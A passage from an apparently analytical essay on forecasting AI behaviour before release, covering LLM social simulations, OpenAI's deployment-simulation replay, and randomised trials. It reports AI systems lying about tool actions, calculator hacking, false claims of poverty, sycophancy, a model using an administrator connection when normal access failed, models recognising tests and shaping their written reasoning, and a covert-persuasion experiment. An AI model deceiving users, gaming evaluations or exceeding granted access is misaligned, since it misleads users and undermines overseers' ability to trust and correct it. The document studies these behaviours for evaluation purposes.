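A simulation's results can depend on choices that look trivial, even when its instructions are neutral. Ye and colleagues tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. They had two copies of the same language model play ten rounds, and ran each version of the game 30 times.

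Ye and colleagues wrote the same character description as a short paragraph and as a bullet list, with nearly the same words. Both players were given this character, and were to maximise their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and adjust their strategy to gain an advantage. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when given the paragraph and 23.0% of the time when given the list.

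The size of the effect varied between models. Ye and colleagues also tried a table as a third format. The largest difference between two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Other changes usually had smaller effects. Rewriting the rules in terms of fairness or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and changing how the game's history was presented shifted it by up to 6.2.

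Interaction often made the difference larger. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by 75.2 points when it played against a copy of itself, probably because each defection gave the other player a reason to defect too. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but for DeepSeek the effect was smaller when it played itself. Errors in individual agents therefore don't reliably cancel out in a group, and testing one agent may not reveal how much its errors will grow.

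The echo chamber simulation was less sensitive to the format of agents' profiles, though the format still mattered. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of cases whether their profiles were lists or paragraphs. But with paragraphs, they replied to or reposted people with different opinions about 5 percentage points more often, and their tendency to keep to their own side was 0.194 lower on a scale where 1 means complete separation. This tendency changed clearly in two of the four models.

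Researchers have no obvious way to choose the right format. They can find out how fast benefits clerks read by timing some, but no fact about real people makes a bullet list more accurate than a paragraph. Keeping whichever version best matches past human behaviour would be a sensible start, but two versions that match it equally well might still give different results for a new AI.

In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues propose that researchers claim no more than their checks support. A simulation used only to suggest ideas would need to be tested under a few variations, and one used to guide policy would need the most testing. These checks would catch many fragile results, but not a simulation that gives the same wrong answer in every format. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that robustness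 is only one part of validity.

### What changes as the population grows

Some simulations now have a million agents. Adding agents can make a simulated city look more like a real one, but it also changes how the society works, because any two people are less likely to meet repeatedly in a city than in a village.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, give a formula for this. Suppose that agents punish selfish behaviour when they hear about it. The total effect of such a mechanism in a population of N agents is

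E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Each j is a route by which information reaches people, such as gossip. The share of decisions it reaches is q, and Δ is how much it changes those decisions. A mechanism such as gossip can fail in a large population because q has shrunk, even if every agent would react to the information exactly as before.

Wu and Xiao first simulated agents that followed fixed rules. Each victim of a selfish act told four other agents, chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and punishment almost disappeared. When Wu and Xiao replaced gossip with a public record, agents had the relevant information in about 93% of decisions regardless of population size, and punishment continued.

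In the simulations, the population at which gossip stopped working was proportional to the number of people who heard each report multiplied by how long they remembered it. Gossip can therefore work in about as large a population when each report reaches four people who remember it for ten rounds as when it reaches eight people who remember it for five. This rule held when agents could remember any number of reports, but not in an earlier version in which they could remember only 20.

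Language-model agents ran into the same limit in a game about giving money to a partner. In a society of 8 agents, one selfish player set off ten punishments, some of which led to others. In a society of 64, gossip affected none of the 945 decisions it could have influenced.

This may be realistic, because gossip also works badly in large human populations. That is one reason people have credit records, courts and reputation scores like those on Freelancer.com. But a researcher who adds thousands of agents without adding such institutions will have left out something that large societies rely on. A result from eight agents may not apply to 64, let alone to a country.

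Wording also affected the results. When agents read only that a certain number of participants had reported a partner, Wu and Xiao found no sign that population size affected their response. When the sentence also gave the percentage, agents punished less in larger populations, even though the number of reports was the same. The models could also change while keeping the same name. Among agents with no information about a partner, the share who gave money rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days.

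Wu and Xiao wrote down predictions before running some of their tests. In one test, they correctly predicted how one model's giving would change with population size and wrongly predicted that another's wouldn't change. Writing predictions down beforehand makes large simulations easier to interpret, but these predictions were about simulated agents, and Wu and Xiao didn't test whether human groups behave the same way.

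### Five towns with the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest illustration of how much depends on the language model. It describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each town began with ten agents in the same roles, such as engineer, scientist and conflict mediator. The agents could visit more than 40 places and had over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places, such as voting at the town hall. They also had a log of past events, a diary and a list of their relationships.

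Agents lost energy over time and died if they didn't replenish it. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. Agents could propose new laws, which needed 70% of the vote to pass. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used all four.

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues. The last column counts the times an agent claimed to have no credits left, usually while begging for more, when the town's records showed it still had some.

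| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | False claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 352 | 7 |

Grok's town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution. In their technical report, Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, fewer than the 352 in the blog post.

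The towns are informative as a test of the models. The company ran each town several times and reports that the general outcome was the same each time, though the exact numbers varied. The towns also showed conduct that a short test could easily miss. Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies about money, though Grok's agents had much less time to tell any. However, the towns used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and the figures come from a single run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that their results don't rank the models or establish causes.

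The results from the mixed town support a weaker conclusion than Emergence AI draws from them. Grok's agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town, which suggests that an agent's peers affect its behavior. Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed town, out of 8,168 actions. In its blog post, Emergence AI presents this as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but three actions by one agent are weak evidence for that. The company also argues that AI systems need formally verified controls. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it describes its business as *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*.

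The five towns can't all be accurate simulations of a human town, because the same people under the same laws would not be expected to live in perfect order in one town and commit hundreds of crimes or die out within a week in another. Akkil and colleagues aimed to study AI agents and didn't compare the towns with a human one. Anyone who wanted to use such a town to predict human behaviour would first have to decide which AI model should play the residents.

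A developer might put a new AI assistant into each town to test whether it increased crime. In Claude's town, the assistant might seem harmless because the residents didn't commit crimes anyway. In Gemini's, its effect could be hard to detect among hundreds of punches and fires. In GPT-5-mini's, the residents would be dead before the second week. To decide which result to trust, the developer would need data on how people in real towns respond to such an assistant, but the simulation was supposed to make such data unnecessary.

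## Predicting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

Simulated people are inaccurate partly because a language model has to predict what a real person would write. AI companies have records of what their users wrote, so a developer can give a new model the same messages and see how it replies, without building a model of society. This method provides the strongest practical objection to premise 2, and OpenAI has tried it on a large scale.

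### Deployment simulation in five steps

OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues divide it into five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
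3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to a list of known ones, and a language model grades every reply against the list. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. If the company releases the model, researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

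Most safety tests skip step 5 because they don't produce a forecast. A 10% failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts isn't a prediction that the model will fail 10% of the time with ordinary users. But if a test forecasts 20 false claims per 100,000 replies, step 5 can measure how far off that forecast was.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, when they made the replay more realistic, but settled them before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

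### How good the forecasts were

Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Actual rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two and still produce a high correlation. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

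Williams and colleagues also compared replay with an older test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). All 13 cases involved forbidden content, the only kind of misbehaviour the older test covers. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it had recorded no failures by any of the four models and so couldn't predict a change. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

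A forecast takes less work if we assume that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The table compares this assumption with the replay for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
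| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in the last row. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

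Overall, the replay did no better than assuming no change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three (p = 0.66). They point out that "no change" is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5 times and for 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The developer also can't trust every large change the replay predicts, because it predicted large falls in both invented facts and calculator hacking.

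The audit in step 3 has a shorter record. Williams and colleagues found that it would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so they call the result limited evidence that the audit works.

### Where the errors came from

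To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced GPT-5.4's real rates, so any difference came from the replay itself, such as software that didn't match the real product. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of using conversations people had with a different model.

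The replay itself caused most of the largest errors. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. This is good evidence for the objection to premise 2. The premise is plausible largely because people may behave differently with a new AI, but here such changes in behaviour mattered less than engineering faults that OpenAI could fix.

However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of the same product, and the check covered only the period from 7 to 21 days after release. Two weeks is too short to show what happens when people come to rely on an assistant. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

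OpenAI has since improved the replay. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives a median error of 1.2 times when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and judged this acceptable. But it had changed the method so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so step 5 failed for that release and those forecasts are much less useful as evidence.

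### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations could also reduce evaluation awareness, since a model is less likely to recognise a test made of ordinary messages. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. Training can also increase it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about models from the period of OpenAI's o3, describes a large training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run.

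Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

| Source of the transcript | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
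|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

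Replaying real conversations largely solved the problem for GPT-5.2, but the results for a newer model are less reassuring. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI gives less weight to the last figure because several models had produced those records.

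The aim was to find out whether Astra would behave better than Sol. Astra took seriously misaligned actions in 34 tasks and Sol in 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer tasks with such actions. The check is sensible, but it misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. That control matters for the forecasts too, because graders read a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception.

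A replay is still much harder for a model to recognise as a test than most alternatives. When Apollo Research tested Astra in invented scenarios, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of them, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw provided little evidence either way.

### When the model can act

Replaying a conversation is fairly simple if the model only writes text. It is harder with a coding agent, which may take hundreds of actions in one task, each of which can depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Researchers can't safely let an unreleased model act on the real systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

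Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. This simulator could look at what had happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past results and read from live services without changing them. To test its realism, they showed a judge (also a language model) a real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. In the later test of Astra, the judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time.

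The method therefore needs a model of the world once the AI can act, though only of the part that the AI touches. Software is the easiest part to model because researchers can copy it exactly. In one replayed task, an employee had asked for fake users in a test workspace. When it couldn't get access the normal way, Astra used an administrator's connection to add them directly to the database. The replay revealed this workaround without harming anything. It couldn't show whether colleagues would have noticed the workaround, or whether they would have tightened the controls or got used to it. The record of the original task also becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different route, so the simulation has the least information to draw on when the new model does something unexpected.

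### Testing by outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private records, so a regulator or university researcher has to trust OpenAI's results or find other conversations. One public source is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free use of ChatGPT in return for agreeing to share what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three recent models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old.

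*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a wider spread, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking about as often as it had with real users, even though no 2023 model was known for it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

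Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about work completed. Errors for six behaviours of this kind were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Companies increasingly sell AI as agents, so outsiders have the weakest data on uses that are becoming more important.

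Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high or, as Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

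### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops after one reply, and some faults become clear only from what the user does next. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a person who asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the program deleted whole rows. The mistake would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't come back to say that all the data was gone. Continuing the replay past the first reply would require a simulated user, and simulated users are unrealistically patient. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer replays, but they were forecasting faults that a grader can see in a single reply.

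The method also takes both the conversations and their number from the past. If X is the new model and Y the old one, the replay measures

r(X → Y) = the rate at which X misbehaves in conversations that people had with Y

while a developer wants to know

r(X) = the rate at which X misbehaves in conversations that people have with X

These are close if people use X much as they used Y. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the replay tests the new model on the population that the old model shaped. Even a perfect forecast of r(X) gives only a rate, not a total. Suppose a new assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 benefit appeals it writes, where the old one made 2, and three times as many people use it to appeal. The replay would correctly show that the error rate had halved, but the number of faulty appeals would rise by half, and the office would have three times as many appeals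 to read.

Replayed conversations don't cover new uses, because nobody has had those conversations yet, and they can miss existing uses too. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, which employers would probably use to sort job applications and government offices to answer letters. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

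Deployment simulation is therefore best at testing alignment in the target sense, if the target concerns the AI's conduct. Graders can compare each reply with a written rule, and real conversations show how often a model breaks that rule in ordinary use. In the disposition sense, the method provides good evidence about common situations but almost none about situations that people have never brought to an AI. It can't test alignment in the consequence sense, because the records don't show what happened to the users or anyone else afterwards. OpenAI could replay every request for a cover letter and find that the new model wrote better letters than the old one, but the data wouldn't show how employers responded to them.

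## What trials with real users can and cannot show

The surest way to learn how employers will respond to better cover letters is to let real applicants send some. Premise 4 is that such trials cost too much to run before the decision they should inform. Judging whether they cost too much requires knowing what a trial would reveal, which depends a good deal on how the trial works.

### Ways of trying an AI on real people

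In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small share of its users, watches for trouble, and widens access if it finds none. This is a good way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a release to 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of producing at least one case, while a release to 300,000 has about a 95% chance. But a staged release has no comparison group, so a rise in complaints may be due to the new system or to something else, such as the end of the school holidays.

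In an A/B test, the company gives the new version (B) to randomly chosen users, leaves the rest with the old one (A), and compares the two groups over the same period. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference at the end almost certainly comes from the version they used. Companies usually compare what their own servers record, such as ratings and how often people come back.

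A randomised field experiment also assigns people to groups by chance as they go about their ordinary lives, but the researchers follow outcomes outside the product, such as whether someone found a job or felt lonely a month later. The distinction between this and an A/B test isn't sharp, since a company could also ask the users in its A/B tests about loneliness.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and newer data. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

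OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release. The model did well on stored sets of questions covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests dealt mainly with the harm a malicious user could do, but also covered conversations about subjects like suicide and health. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Expert testers who spent time with the model didn't name sycophancy as a problem either, though some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies side by side and their patterns of use.

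OpenAI trusted the measured results over the testers' unease. It began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

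This story is encouraging for anyone who doubts premise 4, because real use exposed a fault within days that the tests had missed. OpenAI then undid the release in less than a week. But OpenAI had already run a trial with real users, and it went ahead with the release because the results were good. The trial missed the fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then checked whether users approved. A test scored in much the same way as the training can't reveal that the score is a bad guide, however many people take part. OpenAI accepts that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and it has since committed to blocking a release over the model's behaviour even when such tests look good.

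The episode provides less support for premise 2. Flattery is visible in a single conversation, and OpenAI's written principles discouraged it, so a tester could have caught it with a dozen invented users and some bad business plans. The fault was also easy to notice, whereas nobody would complain within days about an update that made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over a year.

### Longer trials

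OpenAI's first explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) suggests how misleading such feedback can be. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model, ranging from cold, formal ones to warm ones that encouraged a relationship, and asked them to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

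After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to anyone's mental or social health. An A/B test that lasted one conversation would have favoured the warm model and missed the attachment. The experiment suggests that a longer A/B test of the April update with the same buttons might have given a less favourable result, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the update's users, because warmth isn't the same as flattery.

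OpenAI had itself tested longer use, together with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice of subject. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

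By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely than at the start and spent slightly less time with other people. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Everybody in the trial had a chatbot, so the average changes could have come from holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues point out. They also didn't assign how much each person used the chatbot, so it's unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or loneliness led to heavy use.

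The comparison between voice and text is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though this advantage faded among heavy users. But the expressive voice also increased daily use, to 6.2 minutes compared with 4.4 for text, and comparing people with equal use leaves out this effect.

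A trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supplies the missing comparison by having people stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely (p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most of them had used it for work and practical tasks, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked other people for help.

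A grader could read all of those practical conversations and find nothing wrong, because the loss was in conversations with colleagues and friends that never happened. This is a small-scale example of premise 1, and an ordinary experiment detected it in a month. However, the participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give something up may make an effort to use the time well.

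Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised models with 992 people, lasted five days and measured mostly how people treated the AI. According to its abstract, effects on people's relationships remain largely unexamined. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, and the study did not assign people to use companions or not, so the link it found between companionship and lower well-being may have other causes. Randomised trials in medicine can last longer. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, summarises one in which giving new and expectant mothers a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year.

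### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Trials in ordinary life are sometimes reassuring. In a series of short experiments covering 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. An obvious fear is that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to shift the opinions of millions of users.

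Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test this. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent about four weeks getting used to an ordinary version. Then, for eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to raise the subject only where it came up naturally, and at most once in a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version. The researchers had assigned 632 of these to finish with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

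Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21.

The assistant rarely had a chance to make the argument, because basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to talk about, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because the estimated shift was just 0.068 even among people who received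 the argument.

The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations under the secret instructions, much as OpenAI does in deployment simulation, to predict who would hear the argument most. The third of the group with the most predicted openings for the argument had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest. But their opinions changed no more, so the replay predicted what the assistant would write but not how it would affect people's opinions.

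A developer with only the one-conversation result would have overestimated the effect of covert persuasion about tenfold, so this trial was worth running. A determined company might still achieve a larger effect, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and Velez and colleagues didn't train the models to be more persuasive. But they also paid people to hold ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier. They had planned to check four weeks later whether the effects had lasted, but cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small.

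### When one user's gain is another's loss

These trials compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't, assuming that the second group shows what would have happened to the first without it. The assumption fails if treating some people also changes outcomes for the others, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. Each application has a weight, and an applicant's chance of a job is roughly proportional to their share of the total weight. Without AI, everyone has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. An AI then doubles the weight of every application it writes. If p is the share of applicants who use it, the total weight rises from 1,000 to 1,000 × (1 + p), which gives

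user's chance = 20% / (1 + p)

non-user's chance = 10% / (1 + p)

| Applicants using the AI | User's chance | Non-user's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 9.9% | 9.9 points |
| 500 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| 990 | 10.1% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10% | nobody left | none |

Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. A trial with ten users would show that the AI doubles a person's chance of getting a job, which is true for those ten people. If everyone used it, the chance would be 10% again, because there would still be only 100 jobs. A larger trial in the same job market would be just as misleading. With 990 users, the users would still do twice as well as the ten people without the AI, but only because those ten would do half as well as before.

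The example assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. If better applications helped employers find people they would not otherwise have hired, some of the benefit would remain even with full adoption.

Interference can also hide a harm. Freelancer.com's cover-letter button led employers to give less weight to tailoring, even in letters written without the button. If the company had first run an A/B test, giving the button to a random half of its workers, employers' loss of trust in letters would have hurt both halves, so comparing them would not have revealed that harm. The company would have seen that workers with the button got a few more replies.

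### Randomising towns as well as people

Economists have measured interference in a real job market. In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to give intensive help to young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues evaluated the program with an experiment, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They first randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local job markets would be offered the help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Then they randomly chose which people in each area would get the offer. Nearly 30,000 young people took part.

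The two steps allow two comparisons. Within an area, researchers can compare people who got the offer with neighbours who didn't. They can also compare those neighbours with people in areas where nobody got the offer, to see whether the neighbours were left worse off.

After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than neighbours who were not. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas where no one was offered help. The offer's net advantage was therefore about 0.4 points, and an ordinary trial comparing people within each town would have overstated it roughly sixfold. The gain over the neighbours had also disappeared after 12 months. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' loss reached 7.7 points, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of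 social policy.

The evidence for the loss is weaker than this result suggests. The figure of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. In the example with 100 jobs, non-users do worse as more of their rivals adopt the AI, but Crépon and colleagues couldn't show that the neighbours' losses grew with the share of people offered help. They suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect this. Not every programme causes such losses. They cite a study of a British scheme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on those left out, and a study of an online job market that found little effect. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether an AI would only move jobs from one applicant to another.

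AI developers and governments could use the same design. A government could offer an assistant to every claimant in some districts and to nobody in others, then compare the queues to see whether a benefits office could cope with appeals written by AI. A trial that gave the assistant to one claimant in a hundred everywhere would hardly change any queue. Randomising whole schools would show whether teachers set different homework once all their pupils have an assistant, and randomising firms would show whether managers stop hiring juniors. Such trials can test, with real people and no simulation, some of the group effects that premise 2 seems to imply only a model of society can test.

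The price is precision, because people in the same place resemble each other. Statisticians estimate how much larger a trial has to be when it randomises groups instead of individuals with the formula

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated. For 100 schools with 200 pupils each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the result is about 11. The trial would involve 20,000 pupils but be only as informative as an ordinary trial with about 1,800. Adding pupils to each school would help little. The researchers would need more schools.

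The groups also have to be fairly separate. Most people in a French town look for work nearby, so a town is a reasonable approximation to a job market. Freelancer.com's employers and workers can be in different countries, so assigning the button by town would leave users and non-users competing for the same jobs. The website would have to divide its market another way, such as giving the button to everyone who bids for translation work and to nobody who bids for design work, although some people do both.

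### Where the comparison runs out

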